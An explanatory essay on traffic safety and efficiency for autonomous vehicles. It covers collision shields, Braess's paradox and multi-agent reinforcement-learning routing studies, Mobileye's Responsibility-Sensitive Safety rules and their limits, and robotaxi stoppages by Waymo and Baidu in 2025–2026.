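Lichtlé and colleagues wrap the learned controller in a failsafe. The failsafe estimates the time to a collision by dividing the gap to the car ahead by the closing speed. As a precaution, it assumes the car's own speed is higher than it really is, by about 13% plus 1 m/s. If the estimate is 6 seconds or less, the failsafe overrides the learned command and brakes at 3 m/s². A second rule makes the car speed up when the gap exceeds both 120 m and the distance the car covers in 6 seconds.

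The failsafe works like a shield, but the researchers chose its numbers heuristically and did not prove that it prevents collisions. With both cars at 30 m/s, it allows a gap of 30 m. If the car in front then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 56 m. A follower braking at 3 m/s² needs 150 m, so even with an instant reaction it would need a gap of about 94 m. Lichtlé and colleagues therefore add a separate safety wrapper when they run the controller on a real car. In the Nashville test, the trained drivers also had to supervise the system.

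### What the cameras can and cannot establish

Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* reports that the test showed controlled cars can smooth stop-and-go waves when they make up about 5% of traffic. The consortium also reports that a single car with an explicit controller reduced speed oscillations during rush hour. Both claims come from the team that ran the test.

Any such claim is difficult to establish because traffic changes from day to day. A network of 276 cameras records individual vehicles along 4.2 miles of the highway. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (2024) uses the network's recordings from six weekdays in the two weeks after the test. Even without the 100 test cars, the average speed was 36.6 mph on one Tuesday and 27.3 mph on the next. An evaluation has to separate the effect of the controlled cars from daily changes of this size.

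*Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses the cameras' data to analyse more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from nine weeks of morning traffic in 2024. It estimates what smoothing could save, not what 100 cars saved in 2022. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes another learned system on the same highway, which adjusts the speed limits for all drivers instead of controlling a few cars.

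Lichtlé and colleagues measure how much their controller smooths traffic but do not prove string stability. Proving it would require reliable limits on how every human driver between the controlled cars reacts.

### A shortcut that makes every journey longer

Drivers who choose their own routes can also slow each other down, even if they all drive at a steady speed. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the best-known example in 1968. In one version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, through either A or B. Two of the four roads are narrow, so the travel time on each depends on the number of cars on it, *T*.

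| Road | Travel time |
|---|---|
| Start to A | *T*/100 minutes |
| A to End | 45 minutes |
| Start to B | 45 minutes |
| B to End | *T*/100 minutes |

The drivers divide equally between the two routes. Each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so every journey takes 65 minutes.

The city then opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. A driver who goes from Start to A, across to B and on to End needs only about 40 minutes, so others copy the route. Once all 4,000 use it, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and every journey takes 80. But a driver who alone returns to an old route needs 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody gains by switching back.

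Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and traffic engineers call it a user equilibrium. The system optimum is the division of traffic with the lowest total travel time. Here it differs slightly from the old pattern, with 500 drivers on the shortcut and 1,750 on each of the other routes, and the average trip takes 64.7 minutes. Drivers on the shortcut need 45 minutes and the others need 67.5, so the others have an incentive to switch.

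### Why selfish learners can settle on a bad result

Braess's example is a congestion game, in which each driver's cost depends on how many others use the same roads. Every congestion game of this kind has a potential, a single number that changes by exactly as much as a driver's own travel time whenever that driver alone switches routes. To calculate it, we add up for each road the travel times it would have with one car, two cars and so on up to its present number:

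Φ = Σ over roads [*c*(1) + *c*(2) + … + *c*(*T*)]

where *c*(*k*) is the road's travel time with *k* cars. If a driver switches and saves 5 minutes, Φ falls by 5. There are finitely many ways to divide the drivers, and Φ cannot fall for ever, so drivers who switch one at a time, and only to save time, must eventually reach an equilibrium.

This guarantees convergence but not a good result, because Φ is not the total travel time. When the last driver moves to the shortcut, that driver saves 5 minutes, but the 3,999 others on the road from B to End lose 0.01 minutes each. Φ falls by 5 minutes while the total travel time rises by about 35.

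Bounding the harm requires further assumptions. If travel times increase linearly with traffic and each driver is a tiny part of the flow, total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum. In Braess's example, the ratio is 1.24. For steeper delay curves, it can be much larger.

The convergence argument also fails when drivers switch at the same time. Suppose there is no shortcut and 3,000 drivers go through A, which takes 75 minutes, while 1,000 go through B, which takes 55. If all 3,000 switch to B the next day, everyone needs 85 minutes. If all 4,000 then switch to A, the trip again takes 85 minutes. Independent learners update their policies at the same time, so proofs that they converge need extra conditions, such as sufficiently small changes at each update.

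### Ten learning cars among 22

In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) tested whether common learning algorithms converge in practice. In their simulation, 22 drivers make the same trip every day on a network with two routes. The short route has no priority over the long one, so cars on the long route can hold up those on the short one.

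The network has two equilibria. If everyone takes the short route, the average journey takes 53.1 seconds. If everyone takes the long route, it takes 65.9 seconds, but nobody gains by switching alone.

The researchers let the simulated human drivers settle for 200 days and then replaced some of them with learning cars. Each car knew its departure time and how many earlier cars had taken each route, and it was rewarded for a short journey. A single learning car found the best route with every algorithm they tried. With ten learning cars, only two of seven algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, converged within about 8,000 simulated days. Under the other five, the cars still chose between the routes almost at random. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learning cars.

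The table gives average travel times in seconds for runs that began with everyone on the short route. In the last column, human drivers respond to the changed traffic by trying the other route with 10% probability.

| Algorithm | Learning cars | Human drivers | All | All, if humans adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before learning cars) | – | 53.1 | 53.1 | – |
| MAPPO | 57.4 | 51.2 | 54.0 | 72.3 |
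| IPPO | 59.1 | 55.9 | 57.4 | 70.1 |
| QMIX | 67.9 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 65.6 |
| VDN | 69.1 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
| Independent Q-learning | 68.7 | 67.9 | 68.3 | 65.9 |
| MASAC | 69.3 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 70.0 |
| ISAC | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 68.1 |

With the five algorithms that failed, drivers as a group did worse than if all of them had taken the long route. IPPO and MAPPO did much better as long as the humans kept to their routes, but they needed about 6,000 days, or 16 years of daily commuting. When the humans adapted, both algorithms pushed traffic towards the slower equilibrium. Under MAPPO, the human drivers' average travel time rose to 78.0 seconds, 47% more than before the learning cars arrived.

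Companies would normally train such cars in simulation before using them on real roads. Psarou and colleagues argue that existing simulators do not reproduce human route choice well enough for this. Their own network is deliberately simple, with fixed departure times and no random variation, so its travel times don't predict what would happen in a city. Their results do show that several learners together can fail at a choice that each solves easily alone.

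Putting all ten cars under one learning program did not solve the problem. When the cars started from the faster equilibrium, the average rose to 75.2 seconds. For the slower equilibrium, the paper reports an average of 39.5 seconds with centralised IPPO, which would be a great success. But this average, the averages for both subgroups and all three standard deviations are 60% of the corresponding MAPPO figures, so an averaging error seems likely.

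### Tolls

One remedy is to charge drivers for the delay they cause others, which economists call marginal-cost pricing. On a narrow road in Braess's example, one more car adds 1/100 of a minute to the journey of each of the *T* cars there. The right toll is therefore worth *T*/100 minutes of a driver's time.

At the system optimum, each narrow road carries 2,250 cars, so each toll is worth 22.5 minutes. Drivers on the old routes drive for 67.5 minutes and pay one toll, for a total equivalent to 90 minutes. Drivers on the shortcut drive for 45 minutes and pay two tolls, which also comes to 90. Nobody gains by switching, so the optimum is now an equilibrium.

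This result holds in the standard model, where the delay on a road rises with its own traffic and everyone values time equally. The authority must also know the delay curves and the demand. The proof does not show that learning cars will find the equilibrium. The tolls can also leave drivers worse off, since the travel time and toll together are equivalent to 90 minutes, compared with the 80 minutes they lost before. Drivers benefit only if the city returns the money, which is worth about 25 minutes per driver.

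### A reward that includes other drivers' delay

Designers can also put the toll into a learning car's reward, so that no money changes hands. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, use the reward

*rᵢ* = −*eᵢ* − β*mᵢ*

Here *eᵢ* is car *i*'s own travel time and *mᵢ* is the delay it causes to everyone else. The researchers calculate *mᵢ* by running the same day again without car *i* and comparing the other vehicles' travel times. The weight β sets how much *mᵢ* counts.

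With β = 1, the reward depends on the sum *eᵢ* + *mᵢ*, which is the total travel time with car *i* minus the total without it. The total without car *i* doesn't depend on its route, so a switch that raises the car's reward by 5 lowers the total travel time by exactly 5, as long as the other vehicles keep their routes. Total travel time is now the potential, so if cars switch one at a time, each improving its reward, they end at a point where no single car can lower the total further. A better pattern may still exist, but reaching it would require several cars to switch together.

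The experiments used the road networks of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, and Provins, France, with 523. The Provins network comes from *URB* (2025), a benchmark for learned routing. Each vehicle had four possible routes. After 300 days of human driving, independent learners replaced some of the humans and trained for 10,000 days. The table shows how travel times in Ingolstadt changed when 40% of vehicles were learning cars.

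| Reward | Human drivers | Learning cars | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only (β = 0) | 1.66% longer | 3.74% shorter | 0.50% shorter |
| Including others' delay (β = 0.1) | 1.06% longer | 3.79% shorter | 0.88% shorter |

Selfish learning cars thus gained partly at the expense of human drivers, though traffic as a whole became slightly faster. The social reward reduced the harm to humans by about a third. Psarou and colleagues report that this reward also made the learning cars faster, but the difference of 0.05 percentage points is far smaller than the variation of about 0.7 points between runs.

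Larger weights made traffic worse overall, contrary to what the theory might suggest. In Ingolstadt, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 helped human drivers by another 0.1 points but worsened results for the learning cars by 1.3 points and for traffic as a whole by 0.5. In Provins, β = 1 also worsened overall travel times. Noise may be one reason, since *mᵢ* adds up small changes in the journeys of hundreds of other vehicles and can obscure the car's own travel time. The argument for β = 1 assumes that one car improves its route while the others keep theirs, whereas these cars all learned at once.

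The calculation also takes a lot of computing, with 4.14 million extra simulations needed for about 414 learning cars over 10,000 days. Applying the social reward only to the 40% of cars whose routes matter most cut the extra work by about 40%, and human journeys were then 1.25% longer than before the learning cars arrived. When only the most influential 10% had the social reward, their own journeys became 0.18% longer while the selfish learning cars' became 4.21% shorter, which would give an owner a reason to choose a selfish car.

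The simulated humans in these experiments stopped learning after day 300, so the results leave out the kind of adaptation that did the most harm in the 2025 experiment.

### Central assignment

A central planner can calculate the system optimum directly. If each road's delay depends only on its own traffic and rises at a constant or increasing rate as traffic grows, standard optimisation methods provably approach the best division of traffic, although they can be slow on large networks. The planner needs to know where everyone is going, which raises privacy concerns, and drivers have to follow its instructions. In Braess's example, any one of the 3,500 drivers told to avoid the shortcut could save about 22 minutes by taking it anyway.

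A fleet operator can assign routes only to its own cars, but that can still help. Suppose it controls 1,600 of the 4,000 cars and sends half of them along each old route. The other 2,400 drivers all take the shortcut, so each narrow road carries 3,200 cars and takes 32 minutes. Those drivers' trips now take 64 minutes, and the fleet's trips take 77. All of these trips are shorter than the previous 80 minutes, but the fleet's passengers save the least time and would save more by taking the shortcut. An operator that competes for passengers therefore has little reason to assign routes this way.

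### Why a shield does not remove a bad equilibrium

In Braess's example, every turn is legal and safe, and no single driver's choice causes the delay, so a collision shield lets all 4,000 cars take the shortcut. For the same reason, it allows stop-and-go waves as long as each car keeps enough distance to stop.

Designers could treat the delay as a violation, for instance by requiring that no more than 500 cars use the shortcut each morning. This is a safety property, like a limit on a queue, but a shield that enforces it has to select which 500 drivers may use the shortcut, so it becomes a form of central assignment.

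Removing the shortcut from every car's action mask needs no such decision, and it brings the journey back to 65 minutes. But the mask is right only for that level of demand. On a holiday with 2,000 drivers, everyone could use the shortcut and arrive in 40 minutes, but with the mask they would take 55.

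## Robotaxi fleets: cars that follow safe-driving rules and still block streets

Robotaxis share streets with human drivers, who have no shields and haven't agreed to any contract, so a proof that relies on every driver keeping a contract doesn't hold. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a weaker guarantee that a single car can keep, which is that it never causes a crash, although others may still crash into it. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and called their rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

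Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to prevent collisions, not congestion. Since December 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo in the US and Baidu in China have repeatedly blocked streets, mostly by standing still, which a rule against collisions allows. These stoppages are not evidence against RSS, which Mobileye proposed, not Waymo or Baidu.

### Five rules and a distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted rules because testing alone takes too long. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the researchers thought society would expect machines to have at most one per billion hours. A car that has one fatal accident per billion hours has about a 37% chance of completing a billion-hour test, roughly 30 billion miles, without one. Any change to the car's planning software would require a new test.

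They started from five rules of common sense:

1. Don't hit a car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

For the first rule, a car must keep at least this distance from the car in front:

*d*_min = *vᵣ*ρ + *A*ρ²/2 + (*vᵣ* + *A*ρ)²/2*b* − *v_f*²/2*B*

Here *vᵣ* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at *A* during that time and then brakes at only *b*, while the front car brakes at *B* from the start. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. When multiplied out, the formula gives the same gap that Loos and colleagues required in their motorway proof.

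Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, *A* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m before it brakes and 55.1 m while braking. The front car stops after 25 m, so the gap must be at least 40.4 m.

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car has ρ seconds to react. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car that is too close to the one in front must not start moving.

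A similar formula gives a minimum sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if they are too close in both directions, so each car responds in the direction that became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side, for example, must stop drifting towards each other but don't have to brake.

At junctions, one route usually has priority, and cars on the other route must be able to stop before entering the priority route. A green light gives priority, but a driver who has one must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough distance to stop.

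These rules can act as a shield around a learner. In Mobileye's design, a driving policy built with reinforcement learning optimizes for comfort and efficiency, and RSS limits the accelerations it can command.

### What the safe gap costs

At 20 m/s, one lane can carry about 1,590 cars an hour if the cars are 5 m long and keep a gap of 40.4 m. If drivers kept a gap of one second, or 20 m, the lane could carry 2,880. The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

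| Assumption | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |
| Rain halves both braking rates | 70.5 m | 950 |
| One-second gap, without a guarantee | 20.0 m | 2,880 |

The one-second gap works only if both cars have similar brakes. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car starts braking half a second later at only 4 m/s², the rear car needs 60 m to stop but has 45 m.

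*Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to help human drivers brake in time, claims in its subtitle that the method eliminates accidents without compromising traffic throughput. Whether that is true depends on the numbers in the table and on demand. On a road with 1,000 cars an hour, the 40.4 m gap does not reduce throughput. On a busy road, it could cut capacity by 45% compared with one-second gaps. Slowing to 10 m/s recovers some of this loss, because the required gap shrinks to 14.1 m and the lane can carry about 1,880 cars an hour.

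Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these parameters, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others. A higher value for *B* covers more real cars but makes driving more defensive. They argue that traffic could not flow normally if a car had to assume that the one in front could stop instantly.

### The claim that nobody crashes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also claim that no collisions occur if every road user obeys the rules. Their proof considers each pair of cars and uses induction over time. The cars can't collide while they are a safe distance apart. If the distance becomes unsafe, the required response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again.

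Safety proofs for pairs of aircraft did not extend to three, because avoiding two neighbours could require an aircraft to turn in opposite directions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids this conflict on an ordinary road because each neighbour only sets an upper limit on a car's acceleration, so the car can satisfy every limit by obeying the lowest.

The claim has several premises, and critics have questioned most of them.

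The no-crash guarantee assumes that everyone obeys the rules, but human drivers don't, and a car hemmed in on a motorway cannot rule out a crash, whatever it does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore guarantee only that a car that follows the rules is never responsible for a crash. They also require the car to swerve or brake to compensate for someone else's mistake if it can do so safely. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) proves a version of the responsibility claim that includes delays. With delays, two cars can identify different moments as the start of the danger, which makes it harder to decide who should have reacted.

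*No car exceeds the assumed limits.* Suppose the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It stops after 20 m, so a rear car that responds in the slowest permitted way has 60.4 m to stop but needs 65.4 m. It hits the front car at about 6 m/s. The rear car has obeyed every rule, and under RSS's definitions the front car is responsible because it braked too hard.

*The guarantee assumes that conditions stay the same.* *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that a change in the environment can put cars in danger even when they all follow RSS. If rain halves the braking rates in the example, cars that were a safe 40.4 m apart are suddenly 30 m too close. Mobileye's researchers suggest different parameters for wet or icy roads, but a car must detect the change before it can apply them.

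The safety guarantee assumes that cars measure positions and speeds correctly. To reduce sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent systems to detect every object. If each system missed a dangerous object once in about 30,000 hours, both would miss one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. They claim that validating such a design takes on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded driving. This argument requires the systems' errors to be independent, but fog, for instance, could affect both at once.

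*Hidden road users behave reasonably.* A car approaching a blind corner may assume that nobody around the corner is driving absurdly fast, since otherwise it could never pull out. This assumption means that a crash can happen with nobody at fault. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the one in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The follower may be unable to stop or swerve in time to avoid hitting it. The follower is not at fault because it was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from any obstacle, and the driver ahead is not at fault because they took no part in the crash.

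*The proof itself is correct.* *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that Mobileye's proposal describes the motion of cars mathematically but does not state its rules in formal logic, and offers a version that does. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that collisions do not occur, but only for cars moving along a lane. The rules for sideways movement, junctions and blind corners therefore have weaker support than the distance formula.

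Researchers have continued to work on the practical objections. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites an extension for uncertain perception and a study that calibrates the parameters using recordings of human driving.

### Standing still breaks no rule

A street can fill with stopped cars even when every car obeys RSS. The rules let a car brake gently to a halt in a traffic lane and stay there, and each car behind it must then stop in time. They also let two cars that have stopped at a junction both stay where they are.

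Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues knew that overcautious cars would confuse human drivers and block traffic, so they made avoiding this a design goal and chose their assumptions accordingly. But they proved nothing about how soon a stationary car must move again.

### San Francisco: a queue for human help

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco (Roy, 2025, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*). At one point the outage affected 130,000 customers (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

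Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the stoppage. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requests came in that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Its account doesn't give the number of blocked cars or how long they waited.

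A simple calculation shows how such a queue can form. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every 100 minutes, and each request takes one staff member a minute to answer. On average there are 10 requests a minute, so a staff of 25 can nearly always keep up. If an outage makes every car ask once every 10 minutes, the queue grows until about 750 cars are waiting, for about half an hour each. It then levels off because waiting cars make no new requests. Doubling the staff would still leave about 500 cars in the queue.

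Reducing the number of requests works better. If each car sent a request only once every 50 minutes during the outage, the original 25 people could answer them all. Waymo chose this kind of remedy and began giving cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It said its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

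In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that images of the outage also showed some robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if their system handles each car separately. Smith also suggested that Waymo's remote staff might have lost their connection to the cars or lacked a good system for sorting requests, but he labelled this as speculation.

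California regulators said they were looking into the incident, according to Roy. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argued that regulators should require some proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

### Wuhan: a hundred cars stop at once

In a larger stoppage on the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan, China. Police received the first reports at about 8:57 p.m., and their preliminary finding was a system failure (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*).

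In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Singh writes in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Baidu's Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan. Roughly a tenth of the fleet therefore stopped. Independent breakdowns could hardly explain that many failures in one evening.

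Police reported no injuries. But according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, one passenger spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road while lorries passed on both sides. The car's emergency system repeatedly cut off his calls for help.

凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, gives a more specific cause. It reports that 80 to 100 cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and automatically stopped where they were to minimise risk. It also describes several rear-end collisions by drivers who could not avoid the stationary cars. The lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped together, but it is not an official finding.

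Factored shields relied on a similar fallback, but stopping was safe there because the shields kept other robots out of the stopped robot's cell. On a ring road, stopping is far less safe, because the drivers behind may not keep their distance or may see the stationary car too late. The fallback also did more harm because so many cars stopped at once, and 100 stationary cars can disrupt traffic across a city where one would only hold up a lane.

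Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan on 1 April. By 3 August it was again accepting passengers in three districts, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

### Miami Beach: two cars at a corner

In August 2026, Miami New Times reported on a 21-second video of two Waymo cars facing each other at a junction in Miami Beach. Neither moved, and traffic built up behind one of them. Then one car turned right, ending the stand-off. The newspaper could not establish when this happened, and Waymo did not immediately reply to its questions.

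In the video, each car seems to be giving way to the other. If so, this was not a deadlock in the strict sense, because one car eventually moved. But the video can't show what either car was waiting for.

A company could easily design a tie-break for its own robotaxis, using serial numbers to decide which car goes first, much as TCAS uses transponder addresses. A human driver would not know the rule, so a robotaxi that meets one would still need another way to decide.

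Other stoppages involved one car at a time. In March 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly got stuck while turning right at a junction in Culver City, California, according to witnesses in FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City*. The cause was unclear, but since the cars kept stopping at the same place, it was more likely something about the junction or their shared software than cars waiting for each other.

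### Atlanta: too many cars in a cul-de-sac

In May 2026, residents of a cul-de-sac in Atlanta complained that Waymo cars kept circling through it. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, citing CBS News, reports that one resident filmed cars exceeding the speed limit. When the residents put up a sign to slow traffic, a dozen or more cars got backed up.

The circling suggests a routing problem, though BGR's report does not establish why the cars went there. A dispatcher that sends each car to the best place to wait or turn round could choose the same street for many of them. A route that is sensible for one car can congest the street when many cars take it, as with the shortcut in Braess's example.

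Routing can fail in a different way at the edge of a service area. Miami New Times also describes a passenger who said a Waymo car reached the boundary on a motorway slip road and stopped diagonally across the lane. The passenger was stuck for 45 minutes, and a tow truck had to remove the car.

### Fireworks, floods and flat batteries

After the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, crowds jammed San Francisco's streets. According to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026), Waymo robotaxis stuck in the jam apparently ran out of battery and stopped in the road. Witnesses saw cars standing still for as long as 20 minutes. The stranded robotaxis made the jam worse, and Waymo staff and the fire department took several hours to reach and clear them.

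Flooding disrupted the service again on 18 November. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that cars blocked junctions, apparently because they would not drive through water, and that Waymo paused its service in the city. In May, the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. To keep passengers out of deep water without blocking the street at every large puddle, a car has to judge the water's depth, which rules about distances to other cars don't address.

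A week before the flooding, the California Department of Motor Vehicles had banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing a danger to road workers rather than blocked traffic. Three cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets and said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

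### Properties for a fleet

Temporal logic could have expressed a useful requirement for each of the five main stoppages. The deadlines and limits in the table are examples.

| Stoppage | Possible property | Was the necessary model available? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, December 2025 | □ (a car asks for help → it gets an answer within 1 minute) | Waymo could count its cars and staff, but it had no experience of so large an outage |
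| Wuhan, March 2026 | □ (a car loses its connection → it is out of the traffic lanes within 2 minutes) | A lost connection is easy to model, but surrounding traffic and safe places to stop are harder |
| Miami Beach, reported August 2026 | □ (two fleet cars block each other → one moves within 5 seconds) | For two cars from one fleet, a small model of the junction would do |
| Atlanta, May 2026 | □ (at most 3 fleet cars are in the cul-de-sac) | A map and the positions of the fleet's cars would be enough |
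| San Francisco, July 2026 | □ (every car has enough charge to leave traffic) | The model would need a limit on how long a jam can last |

The first three are safety properties because they have deadlines. The companies have not published enough about their software to show whether they had written or checked such properties. None of the accounts attributes a stoppage to cars learning from or adapting to one another, so they are not evidence about multi-agent learning.

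The Atlanta property would be the easiest to enforce. A dispatcher could count the cars in the street and send the next one elsewhere. This would prevent a dozen cars from crowding the street even if nobody knew why they were going there.

Most of the other properties can hold only under assumptions about traffic or demand. Suppose a standing car uses 2 kW and needs 2 kWh to reach a charger. If it enters a jam with 8 kWh, it can wait three hours and still reach the charger, but not four. Similarly, a car boxed in by other vehicles can't leave its lane within two minutes, whatever its software does.

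A limit on the whole fleet, such as "at most 10 cars may stand in traffic lanes at once", raises the same problem as the two cars at the crossing, because whether one car may stop depends on how many others have stopped. A central controller could keep count, but if the cars lose their connection to it, each needs a rule that works without communication, such as driving on slowly to the next safe place to stop.

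China may soon require something similar. According to 凤凰网科技's commentary on the Wuhan stoppage, drafters finished a mandatory national standard for approval in June 2026. It requires an automated car to keep control by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would address a lost connection like the one reported in Wuhan, though a hundred cars trying to pull over at once could still run out of space.
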